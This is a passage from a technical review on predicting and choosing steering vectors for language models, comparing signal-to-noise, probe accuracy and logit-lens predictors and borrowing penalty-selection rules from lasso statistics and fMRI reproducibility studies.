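In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), a logistic probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of a small Gemma model, yet steering along Δμ at the early layers had no effect.

### Tests on newer models and other concepts

The early results came from one model. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) repeated the test on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 26 datasets about personality and attitudes, five about truthfulness and seven about safety. They estimated Δμ on half of each dataset and steered on the other half. They measured the steering effect as the slope of the answer preference against the multiple of Δμ added.

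Besides directional agreement, they used a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of Δμ divided by the total variance in the two classes:

SNR = ‖Δμ‖² / (2dτ)

The table gives the correlation of each measurement with the steering effect, where every combination of dataset and layer counts as one observation.

| Measurement | Range over the six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
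|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Controlling for layer shows whether a measurement can compare concepts, and controlling for dataset shows whether it can find a good layer for one concept. The two measurements have rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.71 for comparing concepts, but only 0.56 each for comparing layers. Two other, more elaborate measures of the shape of the data predicted steering less well.

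To find out why the predictors work, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial hidden states from a known concept direction and a random mixture of other directions. The cosine between Δμ and the true direction had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.90 with directional agreement.

For the signal-to-noise ratio, this follows almost from its definition. With n independent examples per class, the noise in Δμ has an expected squared length of 2dτ/n, so

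cos² ≈ 1 − 1/(n·SNR)

In the earlier example with 500 examples per class, the ratio is 32/8,000 = 0.004, which again gives a cosine of 0.71. The ratio therefore indicates how much of Δμ is sampling noise, and a low value is a good reason to collect more examples before steering.

The ratio can't detect a confound. In the artificial data, the other directions had the same distribution in both classes, so Δμ contained little besides the concept and noise. In a real dataset, Δμ can also contain differences in formality or text length, which increase its magnitude. In the earlier case where all the true statements were formal and all the false ones informal, Δμ was (2, 3), which gives a ratio of 3.25. The ratio would be 1 for the concept alone, with a Δμ of (2, 0), so the confound makes the dataset look more than three times as good.

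Length is a problem here too, because a longer Δμ gives a steeper slope even if its direction is no better. On the personality datasets, the squared length of Δμ alone correlated with the steering effect almost as strongly (0.60 to 0.72) as the full ratio did (0.58 to 0.81) in the Qwen and Gemma models. In the two Llama models, length alone barely correlated with the effect (−0.03 and 0.12), while the ratio still reached 0.70 and 0.65. So the ratio measures more than length, but nobody has checked how well it predicts the steering effect when the side effect is held fixed. Both this study and the earlier one scored only the choice between two answers, not free text.

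### Why these measures cannot choose λ

Choosing λ by agreement or separation would give nearly the same result for every dataset, regardless of where steering works best. Agreement, the average cosine between a unit vector w and the pair differences, is largest when w points along the average of the differences after each is scaled to length 1. That average points close to Δμ when the differences have similar lengths, and Braun found that the relative spread of the lengths was small, so choosing λ by agreement would always give roughly Δμ. Separation along w is always largest at the discriminant direction, so choosing λ by separation would always give the smallest λ that sampling error allows. The two measures can replace many steering experiments for discarding unpromising concepts or layers, but they can't replace the experiment that compares penalties.

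A direction's cosine with one that already steers is more informative. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a steering direction in a Qwen model with control directions matched for side effect on unrelated text. They built some of the controls the same way as the original direction but with randomly flipped signs. Among these, the steering effect correlated at 0.94 with the signed cosine between the control and the original. Every control that exceeded the original's average effect had a cosine above 0.80 with the original.

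This supports Sadeghi and Becker's use of the cosine with Δμ to predict the shape of the steering curve. But the reference direction must first be shown to steer, and a direction with a low cosine may still steer. Their Gemma model responded well to sentiment vectors almost perpendicular to its own Δμ.

### Predictors that use the model's output

None of the measures so far account for what later layers do with the hidden state. Billa used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's hidden state into token scores as if the state came from the last layer. For each layer, he counted how often the correct next word already had the highest score. He then steered along Δμ and recorded the rise in the probability of a target word.

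Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect in each of five models. One suggested rule is to skip steering along Δμ if this accuracy is below 0.05 at every layer, and to expect success if it exceeds 0.1. Choosing a layer by this accuracy also gave the best layer, or one almost as good, for four of five broader groups of concepts. For the fifth, geography, the chosen layer had 0.1% of the best layer's effect.

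Part of the high correlation comes from concepts where accuracy and steering effect are both close to zero. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the models, but 0.84 to 0.93 in three others. Accuracy also clearly failed to predict steering for some concepts. The odd/even concept had an accuracy of 0.27 but almost no steering effect, because Δμ didn't favour the word "odd". Gender had an accuracy of 0.50 and an effect of 0.012. Billa explains this by noting that the target word already had a probability of about 0.4, but that leaves plenty of room for an increase.

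The method applies to concepts that a single next word can express. For these concepts, the logit lens usually had zero accuracy in roughly the first three quarters of the layers. Yet Braun steered several behaviours at layer 13 of 32, and Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness and sentiment a little before the middle layer. Evidently, a direction can affect behaviour through later layers even when applied at a layer where it does not yet favour any particular word. Failing to meet the thresholds would therefore be a poor reason to give up on steering honesty or refusal.

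Billa also applied the logit lens to Δμ itself and read off the target word's score, which correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84. This score could help to choose λ. Unlike the accuracy, it is computed from the direction itself, so it could vary with λ in a way that reflects the model's output. It is a rough substitute for gᵀw, the first-order effect of a push on behaviour. Nobody has yet tested it on regularized directions, and it doesn't measure side effects.

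*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a related approach, ranking a sparse autoencoder's candidate directions both by how closely they align with a probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing candidates that ranked highly on both lists changed the output much more often than removing the same number that ranked highly only on probe alignment, so the probe's weights alone weren't enough to identify the useful directions.

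The number of close neighbours a sparse-autoencoder direction has partly predicts how easily it will steer. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest push that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Directions with many close neighbours tended to need weaker pushes, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55 in one Gemma model but only about −0.2 in a Llama model. The ranking was almost no help in choosing how strong a push should be. Khan and colleagues think that pushing along a direction with many close neighbours also activates those neighbours, which would make the direction easier to steer with but less specific. They didn't measure side effects, so their results don't show whether the directions that steer easily are good ones to use.

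### Detection, steering and removal can disagree

In April 2026 an independent researcher posted an experiment that used each direction to detect a behaviour, to steer against it, and to remove it by projection. It covered four model families and two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy, and compared the mean difference with a logistic probe. Detection mostly worked well, with AUROCs of at least 0.91, and stronger steering steadily reduced the behaviour. Removal was much less reliable. The table shows four cases, with the diagnostic the researcher proposed for choosing a direction.

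| Model and behaviour | Removing Δμ | Removing the probe's direction | Diagnostic cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Worked | Worked | At least 0.92 |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Worked | No effect | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Behaviour rose by 3 points | Worked | 0.54 |
| Mistral, refusal | Failed | Failed in 3 of 4 saved versions | 0.12 |

Neither estimator was the safe choice. In Mistral, the mean difference also failed at detection, with an AUROC of 0.49, but in the other cases, checking detection and steering would have revealed no problem.

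The procedure finds the direction in which examples of the same class vary most, projects it out of the hidden states, and estimates the mean difference again. The diagnostic is the cosine between the original mean difference, Δμ, and the new one. If the cosine is at least 0.80, the procedure uses Δμ. Otherwise, it uses the new mean difference. In Gemma, removing the new direction reduced refusals by 17 points.

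The cosine is √(1 − s), where s is the share of the squared length of Δμ that lies along the top within-class component. The threshold of 0.80 corresponds to s = 36%, Gemma's 0.54 to 71%, and Mistral's 0.12 to 99%. According to the researcher, this component is a confound, such as formality or length. If so, and if the concept itself shifts the state in a perpendicular direction, projecting out Δμ leaves a share s of the concept's own shift in place on prompts where the confound stays the same. That share would be 71% in Gemma, which fits the failure.

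When one eigenvalue of Σ_W is much larger than λ and all the others are much smaller, dividing by e_k + λ nearly deletes the top component and scales the rest about equally. The diagnostic's new mean difference therefore points in nearly the same direction as w_λ. A cosine near 1 means that penalizing the top component hardly changes the direction. A low cosine means that the choice of whether to penalize it matters, but doesn't show which direction is better, because a high-variance component can be part of the concept. For example, removing a component weakened the refusal direction in Llama.

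The threshold needs more testing. The researcher set it after seeing the same 22 combinations of model, behaviour and saved version that were then used to evaluate the procedure, and any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have led to the same choices. The procedure found a direction whose removal worked in all 17 combinations where one existed, and it raised an alarm in the other five. But the alarm comes from carrying out the removal, not from the cosine. The diagnostic can therefore help choose which direction to try first, but the removal still has to be tested.

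Braun notes that the discriminant direction is guaranteed to match Δμ only if the two classes have the same covariance and that covariance is spherical, with equal variance in every direction. The post states that class means are optimal only when the covariances are identical, but that condition is not sufficient. In the correlation-0.9 example, both classes have the same covariance, and Δμ is still 42 degrees from the best separator.

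If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the direction may still be useful for steering. Other directions may carry the same information, or later layers may restore it. Adding the direction can also change behavior even when the model doesn't normally depend on it.

### A minimum AUROC for the mean difference

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether detection along Δμ predicts successful removal for a new concept: giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They computed Δμ within questions, so that it wouldn't just separate easy questions from hard ones, and measured AUROC on held-out questions. Before collecting data, they set 0.70 as the lowest acceptable AUROC. The table shows how removal changed the percentage of correct answers that the model replaced with wrong ones.

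| Model | AUROC along Δμ | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect. The AUROC of 0.632 was well above what shuffled labels produced, so statistical significance is not enough to predict an effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether the model uses its direction. Three models are too few to establish that, especially since the interval for the smallest model includes the effect found in Qwen 7B. Aamir and Bin Adil also predict that removal will have no effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the AUROC is 0.720, but they haven't tested this.

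A minimum AUROC of 0.70 would also have rejected both of Gemma's mean differences in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, even though both steered the model.

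## How do statistics and brain imaging choose a penalty when accuracy and reproducibility conflict?

Statisticians and brain-imaging researchers often want to interpret a model's coefficients as well as predict with them. Both groups found that the penalty that gives the best predictions can also give coefficients that are misleading or vary a lot between samples. They developed several rules for choosing a different penalty, usually with little loss of accuracy.

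### Why the best penalty for prediction is not the best for estimation

The standard example is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Unlike a penalty on squared coefficients, this penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so people use the lasso to find out which predictors matter.

When the predictors are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the lasso moves every ordinary least-squares coefficient toward zero by the same amount, t, and stops at zero. Suppose one predictor has a true coefficient of 1, 100 others have true coefficients of zero, and each least-squares estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Predictions are then most accurate when t is about 0.195. At that value, the relevant predictor's estimated coefficient shrinks to about 0.8, and about five of the irrelevant predictors keep nonzero coefficients. Raising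 t to 0.35 removes all the irrelevant predictors in about 95% of samples, but shrinks the relevant predictor's coefficient to about 0.65 and more than doubles the expected squared error, from 0.06 to 0.13.

*Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) explains that a few extra predictors with small coefficients are acceptable in a model meant for prediction, but not in one meant to show which predictors matter. More data doesn't resolve the conflict. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) prove that when only one of many predictors is related to the outcome, the best λ for prediction selects the wrong set of predictors with probability approaching 1 as the numbers of observations and predictors grow. A larger λ can select the right set, but *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020) notes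 that it may seriously bias the coefficients downward.

Prediction and estimation also conflict in any linear model because, as with probes, errors in low-variance directions barely affect predictions. This matters more for concept directions than selecting the right predictors, since concept directions usually have no zero entries. If the estimated coefficients differ from the true ones by a vector e, the squared estimation error is ‖e‖², while the squared prediction error is eᵀΣe, where Σ is the covariance of the predictors. With two predictors of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the errors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared length of 2, but the first adds 3.8 to the squared prediction error and the second, which lies in the low-variance direction, adds only 0.2.

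### Estimation stability with cross-validation

Lim and Yu (2015), in *Estimation Stability with Cross Validation (ESCV)*, propose a rule that uses both stability and prediction. They divide the data into ten parts, leave out one part at a time, and fit the lasso to the rest for each of 100 values of λ. For each λ, this gives ten sets of coefficients. They use each set to predict the outcome for every example in the full dataset, which gives ten vectors of predictions, Ŷ₁ to Ŷ₁₀, with an average of Ȳ. The estimation-stability metric is

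ES(λ) = (average of ‖Ŷ_k − Ȳ‖² over the ten fits) / ‖Ȳ‖²

so a lower value means more stable predictions. For example, if there were only two fits and they predicted (3, 1) and (1, 1) for two examples, Ȳ would be (2, 1) and ES would be 1/5. Dividing by ‖Ȳ‖² is necessary because larger predictions naturally vary more, and without it a very heavy penalty would look stable just because it makes every prediction close to zero.

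As λ decreases from a very high value, the fits first move apart as their coefficients grow. They often converge again near the right amount of regularization, then diverge as each begins to fit noise in its own sample. Lim and Yu therefore choose the lowest local minimum of ES among values of λ at least as large as the one cross-validation selects. If that range has no local minimum, they take the λ with the lowest ES there. The lower limit on λ matters when the outcome is unrelated to the predictors. ES can still have a local minimum by chance, but cross-validation will probably choose a λ that sets every coefficient to zero, and the rule then does the same.

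They tested the rule on simulated data with 100 observations and 300 predictors, of which only 10 had nonzero coefficients. The table gives averages over 1,000 repetitions for three of their settings. In the last setting, the predictors form ten blocks and are correlated only within a block.

| Correlation between predictors | Rule | Estimation error | Prediction error | Predictors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
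| None, moderate noise | Cross-validation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 46.9 |
| | ESCV | 1.03 | 1.03 | 26.3 |
| 0.5, high noise | Cross-validation | 1.85 | 1.35 | 36.8 |
| | ESCV | 1.78 | 1.32 | 30.9 |
| 0.9 within blocks, high noise | Cross-validation | 2.54 | 1.08 | 28.9 |
| | ESCV | 2.33 | 1.12 | 21.6 |

ESCV estimates the coefficients slightly worse when the predictors are uncorrelated. When they are strongly correlated, it estimates them somewhat better, even though its prediction error is higher. Its clearest advantage is that it leaves out more irrelevant predictors, although it still keeps two to three times as many predictors as there are relevant ones.

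The reduction was larger on real data. In the first dataset, a person looked at 1,500 photographs while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recorded activity in the visual cortex by measuring blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Lim and Yu predicted each voxel's response from about 10,000 features of the photographs. For the 100 most predictable voxels, ESCV kept an average of 30.1 features and cross-validation kept 70.2, while their predictions for new photographs correlated with the actual responses at 0.730 and 0.735, respectively.

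In the four plotted voxels, the features chosen by ESCV clustered in one area of the photograph, while the extra ones from cross-validation were scattered. A voxel in the visual cortex should respond to only one area, so the extra features were probably noise. The clustering is good evidence because the fitting procedure had no information about the features' locations. However, part of the reduction in features doesn't require a stability metric, since cross-validation with two parts instead of ten kept only 41.0 features.

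The second dataset related the release of seven immune signalling proteins to 22 cellular pathways. Lim and Yu compared the results with a model that biologists had built using additional data. Cross-validation selected the most pathways for every protein, often by a large margin, while ESCV selected about as many as the biologists' model contained, or slightly more. In both datasets, the ESCV models were less than half the size of the cross-validation models and predicted about as well.

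ES is not a good measure of stability for a steering vector, because it compares predictions instead of coefficients. Lim and Yu tried comparing coefficients first, but found the differences too erratic when predictors were highly correlated. In the earlier example with a low-variance second coordinate, two samples gave the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the classes are the same size, ES is only 0.005 for these directions, although their cosine is 0. They give almost the same scores when used for reading, but steering along them moves the second coordinate in opposite directions.

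### Prediction and reproducibility in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain, so they compare the weights themselves. The correct map is usually unknown, as *Optimizing Preprocessing and Analysis Pipelines for Single-Subject fMRI* points out, so they measure how well the classifier predicts and how similar the maps from different samples are.

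*The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments* (2002) introduced a method of plotting these two measures against each other. Strother, La Conte and colleagues (2004), in *Optimizing the fMRI data-processing pipeline using prediction and reproducibility performance metrics*, applied it to scans of 16 people who squeezed a sensor with varying force. They split the people at random into two groups of eight, trained a discriminant classifier on each group, tested it on the other group, and correlated the two groups' maps. They repeated this 50 times. Because the two groups didn't overlap, the correlations don't have the upward bias that overlapping samples produced in the tests of language-model probes.

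In one brain imaging study, researchers regularized a classifier by using only the first few principal components of the scans, so fewer components meant more regularization. Reproducibility was highest with about 50 to 100 components, while prediction was most accurate with about 200. They chose the number of components that brought the two scores closest to the point (1, 1), where prediction and reproducibility are both perfect.

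For the map of how brain activity changed with force, the closest setting used 100 components. The map had an artefact across the brain's fluid-filled ventricles and only a weak response in the area that controls hand movement. With 200 components, the artefact disappeared and the expected response was clear. Strother and colleagues didn't simply switch to 200, because choosing the map that matches expectations would defeat the purpose of objective measures.

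A confound can improve both reproducibility and prediction scores. Before the researchers removed slow drifts from the signal, maps that mixed drift with force were as reproducible as the map of force that emerged afterward. Removing the drifts lowered overall prediction scores, because the classifier had used them to tell the rest periods apart.

*Model sparsity and brain pattern interpretation of classification models in neuroimaging* (Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues, 2012) extended this work to the penalties in three classifiers: support vector machines, logistic regression and Fisher's discriminant analysis. It found a trade-off between accuracy and reproducibility. Choosing the penalty for accuracy alone could produce maps that left out known parts of a brain network.

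### Choosing among 1,100 penalty settings

Conroy, Walz and Sajda (2013), in *Fast Bootstrapping and Permutation Testing for Assessing Reproducibility and Interpretability*, measured how often choosing the penalty for accuracy produces an unreliable map. Fourteen people listened to tones in which one sound in five was a "laser-gun" noise. The researchers trained a penalized logistic classifier for each person to detect these noises from about 368 trials and 52,000 voxels. The penalty combined the absolute values and squares of the weights, and they tried 1,100 pairs of strengths. For each pair, ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation gave 100 maps.

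They measured reproducibility as the expected share of maps that include a voxel picked at random from those with nonzero weights in one of the maps. If v_i is the share of maps that include voxel i, this equals Σv_i²/Σv_i. For example, if two voxels appear in every map and two others appear in half of them, reproducibility is 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83.

A classifier is Pareto-optimal if no other classifier beats it on both accuracy and reproducibility. Conroy and colleagues compared two Pareto-optimal classifiers for each person, the one with the highest AUROC and the one closest to (1, 1), a perfect score on both measures. They also shuffled the labels 300 times per person to see what scores chance could produce. The resulting 1% significance thresholds were 0.64 for AUROC and 0.60 for reproducibility.

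Every classifier passed the AUROC threshold. Reproducibility was tested on two versions of the data, one with the brain areas involved in pressing a button and one without. The most accurate classifier passed the reproducibility threshold in only 7 of the 14 people in one version and 8 in the other. The classifier closest to (1, 1) passed in all 14 people in both versions, and its loss in average AUROC was within the standard error. In a similar experiment with pictures, the most accurate classifier passed the reproducibility threshold in only 4 people in one version and 5 in the other.

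Shuffling the labels handles overlapping samples well, because the shuffled data have the same overlap. The comparison between the two choices is less rigorous. Conroy and colleagues reported reproducibility on the same maps they had used to select the classifier, so the joint choice was bound to look at least as reproducible as the most accurate one.

### Three criteria on held-out people

Baldassarre, Pontil and Mourão-Miranda (2017), in *Sparsity Is Better with Stability*, avoided this problem by choosing the penalty on some people and measuring the result on others. Using brain scans of 16 men looking at pleasant or unpleasant pictures, they held out one man at a time for testing and chose the penalty by a second cross-validation among the other 15.

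They compared three criteria. The first used accuracy alone, and the other two plotted accuracy against a measure of stability and chose the penalty closest to (1, 1). One measured stability by the average correlation between maps, and the other by corrected overlap, which is the number of voxels two maps share beyond the number expected by chance, divided by the number of voxels in the larger map. The table gives the results for the lasso, the elastic net (which also penalizes squares), and the sparse Laplacian (which also penalizes differences between neighbouring voxels).

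| Method | Criterion | Accuracy | Correlation | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Accuracy | 86.3% | 0.70 | 52% |
| | Accuracy and overlap | 82.1% | 0.76 | 59% |
| | Accuracy and correlation | 83.8% | 0.83 | 66% |
| Elastic net | Accuracy | 88.0% | 0.92 | 2% |
| | Accuracy and overlap | 84.1% | 0.96 | 81% |
| | Accuracy and correlation | 87.8% | 0.95 | 2% |
| Sparse Laplacian | Accuracy | 87.1% | 0.73 | 35% |
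| | Accuracy and overlap | 81.7% | 0.81 | 52% |
| | Accuracy and correlation | 86.2% | 0.93 | 75% |

Adding correlation as a criterion reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points and made the maps more similar in all three methods. Adding overlap reduced accuracy by 4 to 5 points. For the lasso and the sparse Laplacian, the correlation criterion gave better overlap than the overlap criterion. The number of voxels kept also varied more from one round to the next with the overlap criterion, so the choice of penalty was less stable.

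How stable the elastic net appears depends on the measure of stability. When its penalty was chosen for accuracy, it kept 84% of all voxels, so its maps were highly correlated but overlapped barely more than expected by chance. Overlap is of little use for concept directions, which usually have weight on every coordinate. Correlation is more relevant because it is close to the cosine similarity used for language-model probes.

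However, the correlations are less impressive than they look because any two training sets shared 14 of their 15 people. With that much overlap, even mean differences computed from pure noise would have an expected correlation of about 0.93. That figure doesn't apply directly to penalized classifiers, but it suggests that maps from entirely different people would agree much less. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are not independent.

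They found that different methods produced similar maps under the overlap criterion and concluded that the selection criterion might matter more than the type of penalty. Because the maps are similar, they depend less on an arbitrary choice of method, but all the methods could still share the same bias.

### Reproducibility limits how close an estimate can be to the truth

Kia and colleagues show exactly how reproducibility relates to correctness. Let w₁, …, w_m be directions of length 1 estimated from different samples, and let t be the true direction, also of length 1. The average of the cosines w_jᵀt equals w̄ᵀt, where w̄ is the average of the estimated directions. Writing this product in terms of lengths and angles gives

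average cosine with the truth = ‖w̄‖ · cos(w̄, t)

The first factor, reproducibility, is 1 if all the estimates agree and smaller if they point in different directions. The second, called representativeness, measures whether the estimates are right on average.

Low stability rules out a good estimate of any target, whether the discriminant direction, the mean difference or the best direction for steering. With many independent samples, ‖w̄‖ is close to the square root of the average cosine between pairs of estimates. If that average is 0.5, the estimates can't have an average cosine above about 0.71 with any target.

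Because t is unknown in practice, Kia and colleagues used the mean difference as a stand-in when they applied the idea to magnetic recordings of brain activity from 16 people. They chose the lasso penalty with the highest average of accuracy and estimated cosine with t, excluding any penalty with an accuracy below 0.6. Compared with choosing the penalty by accuracy alone, this lowered accuracy from 0.83 to 0.79 but raised reproducibility from 0.68 to 0.83 and representativeness from 0.45 to 0.74. Using the mean difference itself as the classifier gave an accuracy of only 0.58.

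Representativeness rises partly because the criterion directly rewards similarity to the mean difference. The result still qualifies Haufe and colleagues' view that regularization can't make a classifier's weights interpretable. Kia and colleagues argue that this view holds only when researchers choose the penalty for accuracy alone.

### What the selection rules leave open

A constant estimate is perfectly stable but useless, so all of these researchers combine stability with some measure of prediction, and the result depends on how they combine the two.

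The distance to (1, 1) depends on how each measure is scaled. Suppose penalty A gives an accuracy of 0.90 and an average cosine of 0.80 between samples, while penalty B gives 0.82 and 0.90. The table shows the distances under three reasonable scales.

| Scale for accuracy | Scale for stability | Distance for A | Distance for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | Average cosine between pairs | 0.22 | 0.21 | B |
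| 0 for guessing, 1 for perfect | Average cosine between pairs | 0.28 | 0.37 | A |
| Share correct | Kia and colleagues' reproducibility | 0.15 | 0.19 | A |

Conroy and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They had a second measure of reproducibility, based on how consistent each voxel's weight was, and considered it more informative. They left it out of the selection because it has no upper limit, so there was no ideal point from which to measure distance. (It correlated at 0.95 or more with the measure they did use.)

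The rule also weights the two measures differently from one dataset to another. At an accuracy of 0.7 and a stability of 0.9, a small gain in accuracy reduces the distance three times as much as an equal gain in stability. At an accuracy of 0.9 and a stability of 0.7, the reverse is true. The rule therefore gives accuracy more weight when a concept is hard to detect, although the purpose of the estimate doesn't justify this.

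Changing the scale of either measure doesn't change which penalties are Pareto-optimal, but there may be many of them. If accuracy peaks at one λ and stability at a larger one, and accuracy falls steadily while stability rises steadily between them, every λ in that range is Pareto-optimal. Lim and Yu's rule avoids having to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in stability. It uses prediction only to set a lower limit on λ, then uses stability to choose a value above it. But it doesn't limit how much less accurate the heavier penalty can be.

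None of these studies altered brain activity along an estimated map and measured the effect. Their results support choosing a penalty that gives reproducible maps when the goal is interpretation, but they don't show that such maps would be good for control. For example, each of these rules would choose the same direction in the earlier hypothetical models A, B and C, although each model has a different best steering direction.

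## Which criteria should decide the direction used for control, and in what order?

When the goal is control, the best direction is the one with the largest steering effect for a fixed level of side effects, because only this criterion measures how steering along the direction changes behaviour. The other criteria work better as minimum requirements. Combining them all into one score would require deciding how much accuracy to give up for more stability, which the selection rules from brain imaging do not specify.

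### Accuracy as a check on the layer

The highest held-out AUROC of any direction in the regularized family can show whether the concept is present at a layer. If it is close to 0.5, it makes sense to try another layer or collect more examples. But a low AUROC for a single direction is not a reason to discard that direction, as Gemma's mean difference showed.

AUROC is also a poor guide to which layer to steer, as the results for Llama showed. From three eighths of the depth upward, the best AUROC for each model and concept that Sadeghi and Becker tested varied by at most 0.04 between layers. Over the same layers in Qwen, the effect of Δμ on truthfulness peaked at 0.60 at layer 14 and fell to 0.10 at layer 24, while its effect on sentiment rose from 0.46 at layer 12 to 1.36 at layer 28. (Sadeghi and Becker set the side effect separately at each layer, so the comparison between layers is rough.)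 Finding the best layer therefore requires testing the effect of steering at different layers, separately for each concept.

### Steering effect and its controls

The steering effect at a fixed side effect doesn't measure disruption that is absent from next-token predictions on neutral sentences, so it needs several further checks.

The effect should grow steadily with strength, or else nobody can adjust the push predictably. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models at five strengths each, within the widest range that didn't make the text degenerate. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the scores s at the different strengths a, whose slope is

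Σ(a − ā)s / Σ(a − ā)²

where ā is the average strength. The slope alone is not enough. At strengths 0 to 4, the scores 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and the scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 both have a slope of 0.2, but only the first set rises steadily. One therefore has to look at the individual points too. Ong and colleagues found only minor departures from a straight line. A steady response is still no protection against confounds, because formality could rise just as steadily as truthfulness.

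A direction should also outperform random directions with equal side effects, since almost any push changes some behaviours. In the experiment on "I don't know" replies, Sadeghi and Becker found that strong random pushes also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones, so that pattern alone is not evidence for a particular direction.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 steering methods and uses a different control, a mean difference computed after shuffling the labels of the training examples. This control is harder to beat than a random vector because, as in a real mean difference, its noise is largest where the hidden states vary most. In a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, the real mean difference raised the expression of the concept by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.03 for the shuffled one. For a regularized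 direction, the fair control applies the same λ to the shuffled data. Beating this control shows that the labels matter, but a direction that captures a confound correlated with the labels would also beat it.

A direction can steer well even when removing it changes nothing. The removal test should therefore be required only when the plan is to suppress a behaviour by projection, or when someone claims that the model uses the direction.

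### Stability on disjoint samples

The best measure of sampling stability is the cosine between directions from two non-overlapping halves of the data, averaged over several splits. The cosines should keep their signs, because a steering vector that flips its sign between samples would push the model the wrong way. Gao and colleagues average absolute cosines, which is reasonable for comparing axes but doesn't detect such flips.

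Directions from half the data are noisier than the final one, and for mean differences we can correct for this. If L is the squared length of the true mean difference and V is the squared length of the noise in the full sample, the noise in each half is 2V and the expected cosine between halves is r = L/(L + 2V). The full-sample direction then has a cosine with the true one of about

√(L/(L + V)) = √(2r/(1 + r))

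A half-sample cosine of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 0.82, and a half-sample cosine of 0.2 corresponds to 0.58. The formula is only a rough guide for directions with a small λ.

Once a vector has passed its steering tests, its stability mostly doesn't matter, because only that vector will be used. Stability is still worth measuring, because an unstable direction consists largely of noise. More data would probably give a better direction, and a λ that suits one noisy estimate may not suit the next. Measuring stability also takes little compute, because it requires no steering.

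The stability of the behaviour ultimately matters most. Yang and colleagues trained each method on five different sets of 24 examples and scored the output for relevance, fluency and how well it expressed the concept. In the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, the mean-difference method improved the score by an average of 0.027, with a standard deviation between training sets of 0.039 for a typical concept. A learned method called A-PSR improved it by 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A small standard deviation is therefore a reason to choose a method only if the average effect is much larger.

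### Transfer to other data and phrasings

A direction estimated on one dataset should also steer the model on other datasets, including those with differently worded prompts. Braun, reviewing earlier work, notes that even minor rephrasing often weakens the effect of a steering vector. The simplest measure of transfer is the effect on the new data divided by the effect on the original data.

Yang and colleagues measured this across languages, treating English as the original setting and averaging over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the combined score's gain in the other languages divided by its gain in English. In the other columns, the first figure is for English and the second is for the other languages.

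| Model | Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Mean difference | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 | 0.46 |
| | Prompting | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Mean difference | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.38, 0.67 | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.88 |
| | Linear probe | 0.23, 0.35 | 0.15, 0.35 | 0.16, 0.19 | 1.23 |
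| | Prompting | 1.08, 1.08 | 0.04, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.95 |

The mean difference expressed the concept at least as strongly in the other languages, but it damaged the answers more. A transfer test that measured only the target concept would have missed this damage. The ratio can also mislead, because in the larger model the probe has the higher retention but the mean difference still has the larger combined gain in the other languages (0.30 against 0.26).

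The cosine between directions from different datasets is a poor substitute for a transfer test. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steers models to acknowledge hints in the prompt when they write out their reasoning. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, vectors from every dataset tested worked on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, including one vector that didn't align with the others. In a Qwen model, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned but had no effect.

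*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) finds that transfer also depends on how naturally the trait fits the new task. A failure on one task therefore isn't always caused by the direction, and the test should use the tasks the direction is intended for.

### Damage to unrelated abilities

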